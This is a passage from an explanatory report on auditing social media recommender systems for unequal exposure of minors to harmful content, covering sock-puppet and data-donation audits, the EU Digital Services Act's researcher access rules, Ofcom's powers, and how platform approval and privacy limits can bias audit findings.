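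Chance alone may explain the TikTok result in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*. With 300 videos per account, the gap between 7.8 and 5.7 percent is six or seven videos, and the audit used only one passive account per age. Xue and colleagues ran ten youth accounts and found a median rate of 2.3 percent, but two accounts had rates of about 14 and 25 percent. An auditor who ran only one of those two would have concluded that TikTok showed teenagers far more harmful material than adults.

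The gap on YouTube was wider (15 percent for the 13-year-old and 8.2 percent for the 18-year-old) and is harder to dismiss as chance. But the researchers chose the least restrictive parental settings YouTube offered, so their result describes a child whose parents pay little attention to the controls.

The definition of harm also affected the results. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* counts mild cases, such as parodies of controversial figures, and most of the harmful content it found was of low severity. Its category closest to sensitive content covers nudity, graphic material, sexual services and cruelty to animals. On TikTok, this category made up 3.3 percent of the videos shown to the 13-year-old account and 2.7 percent of those shown to the 18-year-old account. On YouTube, the figures were 5.0 and 2.3 percent. On Instagram, the 18-year-old account saw more of it, at 5.0 percent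 compared with 3.8 percent for the 13-year-old account. The younger Instagram account still saw more harmful material overall, largely because it saw more hate speech.

Interaction could also matter. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect on what TikTok recommended next, and that longer viewing strengthened it. Saffari and Pierri's accounts moved on from each video within a second, so they gave TikTok little sign of interest in anything. None of the three audits varied the time per video, so this explanation is untested.

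The audits agree more closely about searching than they seem to. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* reports that searches made no difference to the 13-year-old's rate of harmful videos on TikTok, but it mainly measured the feed that followed the searches. The other two audits measured the search results and found many more harmful videos there. Saffari and Pierri also found that the feed hardly changed afterwards.

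Better labels and a larger sample would probably have removed much of the disagreement. The best evidence that TikTok shows teenagers less sexual material than adults comes from the winter data for Italy and Sweden, but the reversal in April makes even the Italian result uncertain.

Such findings can go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits of TikTok and got different results, which they attribute partly to changes in the platform and partly to choices of method. In China, Zhou and colleagues found that the share of harmful videos fell by more than 75 percent after an official crackdown in 2025. They also found that age and gender did not drive exposure, but their accounts represented only teenagers, so they could not compare minors with adults.

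### Instagram and the bikini photos

Data donation avoids the problem of artificial viewers. In one version, volunteers install a browser add-on that records the posts on their screens, removes private details and sends the rest to the researchers. A survey can supply each volunteer's age, gender and race. The researchers label the posts and compare the groups, as they would with simulated accounts. They get real behaviour and viewing histories, but they can't change a volunteer's birth date and repeat the same week to see whether the posts differ.

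An early example came from AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems. In 2020 it recruited 26 volunteers to find out whether Instagram favoured photos of people with few clothes on, as Kayser-Bril reported in *Undress or fail*. The volunteers followed a selection of 37 professional creators, 14 of them men, who worked in fields such as food, travel and fitness. A browser add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts appeared at the top.

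Posts with women in bikinis or underwear, or with bare-chested men, made up 21 percent of the posts the creators published and 30 percent of those the volunteers saw. The difference measures amplification relative to what the creators published. A post with a woman in a bikini or underwear was 54 percent more likely to appear in the volunteers' feeds, and a post with a bare-chested man was 28 percent more likely. Posts of food or landscapes were about 60 percent less likely to appear.

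The technical note by Schacht (2020), also titled *Undress or fail*, gives slightly different figures, 56 percent for women and 35 percent for men. It also reports results using Google's automatic rating of how "racy" a picture is. By that measure, racy posts had a larger advantage when the creator was a man (38 percent) than when the creator was a woman (23 percent). The study is therefore weak evidence that Instagram pushed women harder than men to undress, though it suggests that both gained an audience by doing so.

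Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research "flawed in a number of ways" and said that it ranked posts by what users had shown an interest in, not by "the presence of swimwear". This alternative explanation was reasonable, because some volunteers may have lingered on the bikini photos even though they had followed the creators for the study. About a third of the volunteers with enough data did not show the overall pattern, and Schacht acknowledges that a few volunteers supplied much of the data. The significance tests also treated every sighting as independent, although the same few hundred posts appeared repeatedly. However, Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that listed the "state of undress" of people in a photo as one of the factors that could be used to predict engagement.

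Even the volunteers' accounts may not all have been typical. AlgorithmWatch's *Help us unveil the secrets of Instagram's algorithm* invited people without an Instagram account to create one for the experiment, and the feeds of these new accounts would have been more like those of simulated accounts.

About 1,500 people installed the add-on. In May 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook requested a meeting and said that the project broke its terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. Facebook also objected that the add-on collected pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing their own feeds, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. Facebook mentioned moving to "more formal engagement", which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on July 13 and deleted its data,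 because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "we did not threaten to sue them" and that the company had looked for ways to let the project continue.

Facebook could not prevent AlgorithmWatch from investigating its question and publishing the findings, but it stopped the larger study that might have confirmed or overturned them.

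### Unequal exposure to advertisements

AlgorithmWatch measured which posts Instagram favoured but did not compare groups of viewers. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. They adapted an add-on from New York University's Ad Observatory, whose researchers had lost their Facebook accounts in August 2021. Ali's team began recruiting a paid panel of Americans that November, and 132 people supplied enough data, each taking part for three months.

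The panel recorded 165,556 impressions of 88,509 different advertisements. The researchers and two trained students labelled about a third of these by hand, and monthly surveys asked participants which advertisements they disliked and why. Four kinds stood out as problematic: deceptive advertisements, clickbait, products that Facebook appeared to prohibit, and sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Violence was not a category, so the results are useful here mainly for demonstrating the method.

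Ali and colleagues found that problematic advertisements made up about 10 percent of what the median participant saw, but some people saw more than three times that share. Deceptive advertisements were spread less evenly across viewers than neutral ones, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.48, and just 36 people received 80 percent of the deceptive impressions.

With other characteristics held constant, the share of advertisements that were problematic was also 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people, and 6.4 points lower for women than for other participants. The share that was clickbait was 1.3 points higher for Black participants.

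Advertisers choose whom to target, so they could have caused these gaps. To check, Ali and colleagues looked only at advertisements that were open to every adult in the United States. The older participants still saw 7.7 points more problematic material, and the women 5.9 points less. The extra clickbait for Black participants was no longer statistically significant, but there was a new gap, with Hispanic participants seeing 2.8 points more deceptive advertisements. Facebook's system determined who saw which of these untargeted advertisements. It may have been responding to the participants' earlier clicks, but an observational study can't separate the effect of those clicks from other factors in the system.

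An audit of sensitive content needs a similar design. A panel of viewers who had given their ages could record their ordinary recommendations with the same kind of add-on, and researchers could label violence and sexual content separately. But the add-on recorded only what people saw on a computer, and teenagers mostly watch on phones.

More recent projects have covered phone use by relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets Europeans ask a company for a copy of their personal data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes the steps for TikTok. Participants request their data in the app, wait for TikTok to supply it, and upload the file to a website that removes private messages and internet addresses before accepting it. The researchers invited 1,590 people who had completed a survey. Of these, 430 signed up and 203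 of those never came back, so at most one in seven of the people invited shared their data. People who watch a lot of violent or sexual material may be especially reluctant to share their history, and the researchers can't label videos that have since disappeared from TikTok.

### Small samples, artificial viewers and terms of service

Critics of unauthorised audits often object that the samples are too small, but how large a sample needs to be depends on the claim. A single graphic video shown to an account registered as 13 disproves a claim that the platform never shows such videos to 13-year-olds. Estimating a gap between age groups takes many accounts, and adding videos from the same few accounts is a poor substitute. With labelling as cheap as it was for Saffari and Pierri, auditors could reasonably run dozens of accounts per group and publish the rate for each account.

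The objection to artificial behaviour is stronger. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) reports that the Wall Street Journal used hundreds of automated accounts to show that TikTok drew viewers into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment a few months later and found no such effect. The article also notes that automated accounts are much easier to build for a computer's browser than for a phone app, although most people use the app and may get different recommendations there. Le and colleagues have since shown that a program can operate the app.

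Two accounts with the same artificial habits still make a fair comparison, since only their ages differ, but the rates they record are not a fair measure of what real users see. Saffari and Pierri suggest treating their figures as upper bounds on what TikTok can serve under simple rules of engagement. That seems too generous to the platform, because a real teenager who lingers on fight videos could see many more of them than an account that leaves every video within a second.

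Volunteers use the platform as they normally would, but they are a self-selected group. Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in the same AlgorithmWatch article, argues that add-ons attract people who are already keen on auditing, and that GDPR downloads are a more ethical source if researchers can assemble a representative group. Companies have the information needed to draw such a sample. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch that audits would be most reliable if outsiders carried them out together with the platform.

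Terms of service are the hardest of these problems for auditors to solve on their own. Ali and colleagues accept that Facebook's rules prohibit automated collection. They argue that the public benefit outweighs the risk to the company, and that collecting material a person could have viewed by hand does not violate the main American law against computer misuse. They also limited harm by causing no extra ad impressions and not sharing participants' data. Privacy is a fair concern when a feed contains other people's photos, but researchers can reduce the risk by deleting those photos or, as Saffari and Pierri plan to do, releasing video IDs instead of the videos.

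A platform can still close the accounts auditors use. *The DSA's Blind Spot* lists the effort of avoiding bans, along with computing costs and constant human supervision, among the reasons its audit covered only four topics in one location for ten days. AlgorithmWatch notes that Facebook can also change its terms with 30 days' notice. Without legal protection, auditors who never asked for permission may still have to stop when the platform objects.

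## The case for access required by law

A company can often stop an audit of its algorithm, whether the auditors ask its permission, as they did with Dailymotion, or work without it, as they did on Instagram. Supporters of access required by law want a regulator or a court, rather than the company, to decide whether an audit can proceed.

The best argument for access required by law is that platforms' refusals bias the evidence as well as reducing it. Suppose that teenagers' exposure to violent content is 1 percentage point higher than adults' on five platforms and 5 points higher on another five. If only the first five agree to an audit, auditors will report an average gap of 1 point, when the average across all ten is 3. Better software and larger samples would not correct this error, because the platforms with the larger gap refused to take part.

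Companies sometimes already have the findings that outside auditors are looking for. Meta had its own study of eating-disorder content on Instagram, but the public learned of the result from Reuters. An outsider who wanted Meta to repeat the study, or to do one on violence, could not compel it to. In October 2025, the European Commission accused TikTok and Meta of obstructing researchers, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that European law makes openness to scrutiny "a duty, not a choice", as Verdict reported.

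### Which platforms the European law covers

The EU law that requires access is the Digital Services Act. Parts of it apply to every online platform, including the rule that made Dailymotion publish a statement about its recommender. The strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates if at least 10 percent of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visit them each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists these companies' duties, which include assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" of their services, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

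Dailymotion does not appear to be a designated company. It is French, but Peers lists the designated EU companies as Booking.com, Zalando and two pornography sites, so Dailymotion's European audience is probably below the threshold. Researchers who want to study the cut-off in its suggestiveness scores would still need its cooperation. LinkedIn, the other company in the Christchurch pilot, is designated, and the Commission added Reddit in August 2026. The duties begin four months after designation, so researchers should soon be able to request the impression records that OpenMined's programme with Reddit seems to lack.

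### How a vetted researcher gets data

A researcher at a Dutch university who wants to know whether TikTok shows 13- to 15-year-olds more violent videos than it shows adults can request TikTok's internal records under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. She applies to a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator rather than to TikTok. Each EU country has one, and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision because TikTok has its European base in Ireland. She can apply to it directly or through the Dutch coordinator, which first gives a non-binding opinion.

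Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions for access, under which a newspaper would not qualify. The researcher must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. She must be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and show that she needs the data and the time period she requests. The research must improve understanding of systemic risks in the EU and of measures against them, and she must publish the results free of charge.

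Her subject should meet the condition on risks. According to Peers, the systemic risks the act covers include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence. A video can therefore be relevant even if it is legal and TikTok's rules allow it.

The Commission adopted more detailed rules, known as a delegated act, in July 2025. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that they took effect on October 29 that year. The rules list examples of data that researchers might request, including individual users' exposure to content, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. These cover nearly everything an auditor of unequal exposure could want, although she could not make TikTok run a new experiment.

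The researcher still has to decide how much data to request. Monthly counts of violent impressions for each age group would reveal little about individuals, so she could easily defend the request as proportionate. But the counts would not show whether a few heavily exposed teenagers accounted for most of the gap between age groups. To find that out, she would need a record for each viewer, for which the regulator would expect much stricter safeguards.

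If Coimisiún na Meán accepts the application, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", a legal demand for the data. TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

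The first of those grounds could matter a great deal for legal content. If TikTok has never labelled permitted videos of fights as violent, it can truthfully reply that it has no count, by age, of impressions for violent videos. The researcher would then have to request impressions for each video and label the videos herself.

A platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision can go to mediation. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may instead have to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act. The deadlines for these appeals are tight.

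The coordinator also decides how the data reach the researcher, taking into account legal, organisational and technical conditions, according to the European Commission's description of the delegated act. Sensitive records may require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that the raw data do not leave. Under European law, the operator of such an environment can supervise all processing, including downloads and exports. Someone may therefore still check her tables before she exports them, and may remove small groups or add noise, which can change her estimates. If TikTok ran the environment, its staff might also see her code. But they would have no general right to reject her question, which is the main difference from the Dailymotion audit.

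### The first applications

The application portal opened on October 28, 2025. That day, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. To study how paid political content spread, they requested internal records, such as the posts users had reported, and public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

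The substantial reasons were that the team had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that it could meet the security requirements. There was also a paperwork problem, because the three worked full time at universities but had sent their proof in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start. They also note that they applied before regulators had published much of their guidance.

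Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications mainly covered risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. In a September conference talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

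The delegated act gives a coordinator 80 working days (about four months) to decide, but approvals have not come quickly. Weller said that coordinators question applicants several times before they consider approval. Because of the delay, platforms had not yet had a chance to object. Supporters value Article 40 mainly because it can compel an unwilling company to answer, but after more than ten months nobody had tested whether it would.

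### Public data and protection for auditors

Article 40 also covers data that anyone can see on a platform, which researchers request directly from the company. The conditions listed by the European Commission (2025) are similar to those for internal records, but researchers do not have to belong to a research organisation, so a nonprofit like AlgorithmWatch can apply.

Public data do not show who watched a video, but they can supply a baseline. A researcher who knew what share of TikTok's public videos were violent could compare it with the share in the feeds of simulated accounts or volunteers.

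In a March 2026 summary, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of the applications it received for data access, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Approval does not guarantee good data. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's and Meta's procedures and tools put up barriers for researchers who requested access, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from scraping. Facebook relied on such a ban against AlgorithmWatch, but a very large platform can no longer safely do so against researchers who meet the act's conditions.

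The protection probably has gaps. An auditor who registers an account with a false age and records its personalised feed may not be collecting "public" data. Weller noted that platforms and researchers still dispute the line between public and private.

Enforcing the right can also be slow. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and the group sued in February 2025, the month of the election. In a later case about Hungary, a Berlin court ruled that the researchers should have sued in Ireland, and they had to win an appeal. In Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a representative said the group had to keep weighing whether such lawsuits were worth it.

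### Audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to hire an independent firm every year to check whether it complies with the act. The platform has to give the firm access to its data and premises, so the auditors can see far more than most academics. But the audit covers the duties in the act, and nobody outside can ask the auditors to compare teenagers' exposure with adults'.

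The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how the first auditors used their access. The act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and to let users change them, with at least one option that does not use profiling. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how auditors checked that these options worked.

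| Platform | How the auditor checked users' options |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Read the company's description of the system and looked at sample changes |
| Pinterest | Examined documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main factors |
| Snap | Checked whether a sample of systems had gone through the company's own testing and approval |
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after a change of options |
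| X | Planned tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

Only the YouTube audit seems to have compared the recommendations themselves. Chapman also found that the act doesn't define key terms, so companies and auditors supplied their own definitions. He was struck by how little there was in the reports about data from the platforms, even though companies already measure users' behaviour and experiences in many ways.

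In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions from a smaller set of platforms. They examined recommender transparency, the profiling of minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. Auditors of different platforms used inconsistent methods to check the same rules, and their tests of AI systems lacked technical depth.

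Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to the auditing standard ISAE 3000, whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods can establish that a control exists and works on the day of the check. For example, an auditor might confirm that a platform has a rule against showing graphic videos to minors and that its staff follow the procedure, without finding out how many graphic videos minors see.

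A platform's own explanations may not help either. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They recommend that auditors also use simulated accounts and work through an example for the rule on minors. That rule bans advertising based on minors' profiles, so auditing compliance with it would not measure how much violent or sexual content the recommender shows teenagers.

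They also warn that auditors who depend on platforms for money may go easy on them, though this does not always happen. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, the firm it had hired, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports assess companies against the act's requirements and do not establish whether users are safe.

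### Britain and the United States

British law gives its strongest powers to the regulator, Ofcom. In February 2026, Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023 to demand figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies went to court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta argued that the request had no clearly defined purpose, and TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate process with its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed the request.

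The High Court ruled for Ofcom on October 30 and rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom can fine companies up to 10 percent of their global turnover for the most serious breaches.

The number of users who saw harmful content is more useful than a count of removals. Over a long period, though, nearly every user will have seen some, so the number has the same weakness as the TikTok measure of sessions with at least one harmful video. Ofcom would do better to ask for harmful impressions and total impressions in each age group.

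Independent researchers in Britain do not have a comparable right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a system for giving them access, but in September 2026 the system did not yet exist. That month, a government-funded taskforce recommended three ways to improve access: clearer guidance on scraping, common standards for data donation, and an independent body, set up by law, to accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' records (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

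Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers need all three. Guidance on scraping could come soon, followed by a "safe harbour", a law protecting researchers who collect public data under certain conditions. The new body would take longer because the government still has to settle its funding, management and technical design.

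In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is still a bill, though Boutopoulou notes that senators from both parties have reintroduced it. Under the 2023 version, researchers would have sent proposals to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have had to supply data for the projects it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits over collecting data automatically if they followed privacy safeguards. Such a law would have helped the Ad Observatory researchers whose accounts Facebook closed in 2021, though they would still have needed a way to get their accounts back.

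### Objections to compulsory access

Privacy is the most serious objection, because a record of the violent and sexual videos someone has watched could do them lasting harm if it leaked. Weller described how platforms argued that researchers would be careless with such data, and observed that the same companies regularly sell data. This apparent inconsistency does not make the records any safer, so secure environments are a better answer to the objection. A regulator could even require a platform to accept remote queries of the kind Dailymotion ran, so that the researcher received only group totals and the platform could no longer refuse access.

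Companies also worry about trade secrets. Under the European rules, a platform can ask for a request to be changed on these grounds, but it must offer suitable data in another form. Deciding what is suitable is difficult. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the act nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that companies use this to offer only anonymous, predefined totals. Researchers could not identify the most exposed viewers from such totals. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, has promised to balance research, privacy and businesses' "legitimate interests", so companies can expect their objections to be considered.

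Complying with access laws costs platforms money, though it is hard to know how much. X told the High Court that Ofcom's request would cost it millions of pounds, but the court still found the demands proportionate. A request for existing impression counts should cost much less than one for new measurements. Access laws also burden regulators and universities. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to assess most of the applications. A small university may not have the lawyers and security specialists that Goanta and Iamnitchi recommend.

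Delays may hinder research on recommenders more than research on most subjects. The gap between Italian teenagers and adults on TikTok reversed within about three months, less time than a regulator has to decide on one application. A researcher could still study both periods from old logs if TikTok had kept them, but an auditor using simulated accounts has to run the accounts during those periods. Slow access is therefore reasonable for investigating a persistent gap, but it is a poor way to warn parents about a new one.

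Some critics fear that governments will gain influence over research. In *Data Access for Researchers*, the free-expression centre CELE objects that coordinators have wide discretion over whom they approve. It adds that they can reject a request if the information is available elsewhere, unless the applicant shows why she still needs the platform's data. Matheson notes that the Irish regulator can also end a researcher's access if she no longer meets the conditions. A regulator might be tempted to use these powers against a study showing that its own child-safety rules had failed.

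The reply to concerns about government interference is that a regulator has to apply published conditions, and researchers write their own questions. Under a voluntary system, a company can refuse access without giving a reason. The risk of interference is still serious enough to support the British proposal for an independent body, especially in countries where the government already puts pressure on universities.

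The law also limits which questions researchers can study. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers can be based anywhere in the world but must study risks in the EU. They could compare teenagers in Italy and Sweden, but could not use Article 40 to find out whether American teenagers see more violence than either group. This limit follows from the EU's jurisdiction, and other countries could pass their own laws. Within the EU, researchers need a separate application for each platform, so they might get TikTok's records without Instagram's. They must also specify the records they want before seeing them. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial.

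## What approval rules and privacy limits hide

An auditor can report every query result accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion about unequal exposure, because the platform may refuse some queries and, to protect viewers' privacy, add noise to the results or leave out small groups. A large gap found despite these limits is usually credible, but a finding of no gap is harder to interpret because there may be a gap in something the auditor could not ask about or see.

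### TikTok's and Meta's research environments

TikTok and Meta let approved researchers analyse public content in controlled computer environments. TikTok's is called the Virtual Compute Environment (VCE). According to TikTok's *Getting Started* guide, updated in November 2026, researchers first test queries on a random sample of public data. The guide lists the daily limit for this stage as 5,000 records in one place and 100,000 in another. Researchers then submit a script, which runs on all of TikTok's public data and may output only aggregates, such as averages or regression coefficients. TikTok reviews the results and emails the researchers a download link.

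Meta's Content Library is an archive of public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An outside body, the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), reviews research proposals under a partnership Meta (2025) announced in December. Researchers can analyse the posts with their own code in Meta's Secure Research Environment or in a Virtual Data Enclave at the University of Michigan's Social Media Archive (SOMAR). The table draws on TikTok's guide and Meta's *Secure computing platforms*.

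| | TikTok's VCE | Meta's environment | SOMAR's enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers see individual records? | Only a sample, in the test stage | Yes | Yes |
| What can they take out? | Aggregated results | Code and images, but not tables or summary statistics | Code, charts, tables and summary statistics |
| Who checks it? | TikTok | Software | SOMAR |

Meta's software removes text output from a researcher's files but keeps images, according to Meta's *Export Jupyter notebooks*, so a chart of views by country would pass but a table of the same figures would not. This may have changed, since Meta expected to add a fuller review in early 2026 and its general overview lists tables and statistics among permitted exports. Meta's environment is free. SOMAR has charged $371 a month since March 2026, plus $1,000 to set up a new user.

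Neither Meta's nor TikTok's documents describe any data on who saw each post. TikTok's guide lists 11 fields for filtering videos, including the description, region and view count, but none describes the viewers or marks violent or sexual content. Researchers could not fill this gap with their own data in Meta's environment, because Meta's *Frequently asked questions* forbids uploading datasets there.

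### What approval does to an auditor's questions

When a company must approve each query, an auditor who has spent months negotiating access may decide not to ask about 13-year-olds and violent videos, because she expects a refusal or wants the company to work with her again. This is an inference, since questions that nobody proposes leave no record. There is better evidence that researchers change their plans when they get no access at all. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes how the Slovak research institute applied for TikTok's API, still had no access a year and a half later, and turned to auditing from outside.

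Platforms also refuse some of the questions researchers do propose. TikTok warns that it will reject scripts that request data on individuals. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok’s Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* reports that researchers get little feedback on why TikTok rejects a script. Some companies review exports for more than privacy. In 2022, Meta's *Policy guide* for an older research programme barred exports containing either personal data or Meta's confidential material. Beers and Toner do not report whether Dailymotion refused or narrowed any of its auditors' questions. Readers would be less likely to notice a narrowed question than a refused one.

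Delays are better documented. Democracy Reporting International gained access to the VCE in January 2025 and wanted to monitor TikTok before the German election in February. *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organization received no results file in those two months. Its queries were pending for months, and TikTok gave no estimate of when they would finish.

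Slow answers hinder follow-up questions most. An auditor would probably start with something simple, such as the average exposure rate for each age group. If the averages were equal, she would next want to check the most exposed viewers, then violence and sexual content separately, then new accounts. At three weeks per query, all four would take 12 weeks. If her funding ran out after the first, she could truthfully report equal averages but would not know whether a small group of teenagers saw far more violence than anyone else.

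The platform learns what the auditor suspects, so its staff could prepare a public response or change the recommender before she requests newer records. Neither Beers and Toner nor the critics of TikTok's VCE report a case of this, so it is a risk, not an established effect. The risk is greater when a company reviews results as well as code, because its staff then know the findings when they decide whether to release them. TikTok says it reviews only results, and only to check that they don't identify individuals, but Alvarado Rincón and colleagues and KInIT write that it reviews scripts too. On either account, TikTok's staff can see a finding before the researcher does.

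Even an approved query can use only the fields that the platform supplies. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured what was missing from two companies' research APIs. They collected over 4,000 posts by running one simulated account on Instagram before the 2024 American election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election. Through the research APIs, they could find about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

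The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects a rule that excluded personal accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then, in November 2025, to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5 percent of the posts. On TikTok, deletion may explain most of the loss, since 23 percent of the posts were no longer online by early March. Political posts disappeared more than twice as often as others (46 percent against 21 percent). If violent posts also disappear faster than average, an auditor who relies on the API will underestimate how many of them people saw.

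Missing labels are a more lasting problem for audits of sensitive content. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser for a single post, but the research API had only 100 of them. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields recorded content warnings or reduced distribution. A researcher could therefore find a violent post in Meta's library without knowing whether Instagram had limited its distribution. Meta also left age-restricted posts out of the library on the grounds that they were not publicly accessible.

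### Accurate results that mislead

Suppose an auditor wants to compare boys' and girls' exposure on a video platform, and the true rates are as follows.

| | Violent content | Sexual content | All sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Girls | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Suppose a platform refuses to release separate figures for violence and sexual content but approves a query on the two combined. The auditor correctly reports a rate of 4 percent for both boys and girls. Readers would probably conclude that the two groups have much the same experience, although boys see three times as much violence as girls, and girls see three times as much sexual content as boys.

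Further approved queries could make this worse. If the auditor repeated the comparison for 20 countries and found no gap in any of them, her conclusion would look much stronger, but all 20 results would have the same omission.

A published log of requests and refusals would help readers notice the problem. Here, it would show that the auditor had requested separate figures and that the company had refused. Readers still would not know the separate rates, but they would know that the audit had left them out. Over many audits, a log could also reveal patterns that the company should explain, such as approving nearly every query about creators but refusing half of those about minors.

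The log would need to include requests that auditors narrowed or withdrew, the reason for each decision, how long it took, and whether the company's staff had already seen the result. Someone other than the company should keep it. Registering a research plan in advance, as the GPAI experts proposed for their study, has a similar purpose but would miss follow-up questions that arise from the first results. No log could record questions auditors were too cautious to propose. A company might also fairly ask to delay publishing an entry that would help spammers.

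### How far weaker data change an audit

The data an auditor gets after approval may also be too limited for her purpose. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated how such limits affect audits of algorithms that make yes-or-no predictions about people. One algorithm predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers trained each algorithm on 70 percent of its data and used the rest to audit it for racial gaps.

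For the parole algorithm, they measured the statistical parity difference, which is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A group exposure gap has the same form, with sensitive impressions in place of positive predictions. For the insurance algorithm, they took account of whether predictions were correct, using each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

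average odds difference = [(TPR(A) − TPR(B)) + (FPR(A) − FPR(B))] / 2

Both algorithms had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also made versions with large ones. They then gave the simulated auditor three levels of access:

- **Group totals.** The auditor gets only the number of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind for each group.
- **Records with predictions.** She gets a record for each person and either has the algorithm's predictions or can run the algorithm to obtain them.
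- **Records without predictions.** She knows the type of algorithm and its settings but has to build her own copy, which uses up 70 percent of her data.

To test reliability, Zaccour and colleagues repeated each audit on 100 random splits of the data and measured what share of the estimates fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of an audit with complete data. An estimate outside this interval could still identify the right group, so a low share does not always mean a wrong verdict.

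Group totals worked well in large samples, even with noise added for differential privacy. When the true gap was large, all the estimates were within the range at a privacy parameter (ε) of 0.5. At 0.05, which gives much stronger privacy, 63 percent of the estimates for parole and 73 percent of those for insurance were within the range.

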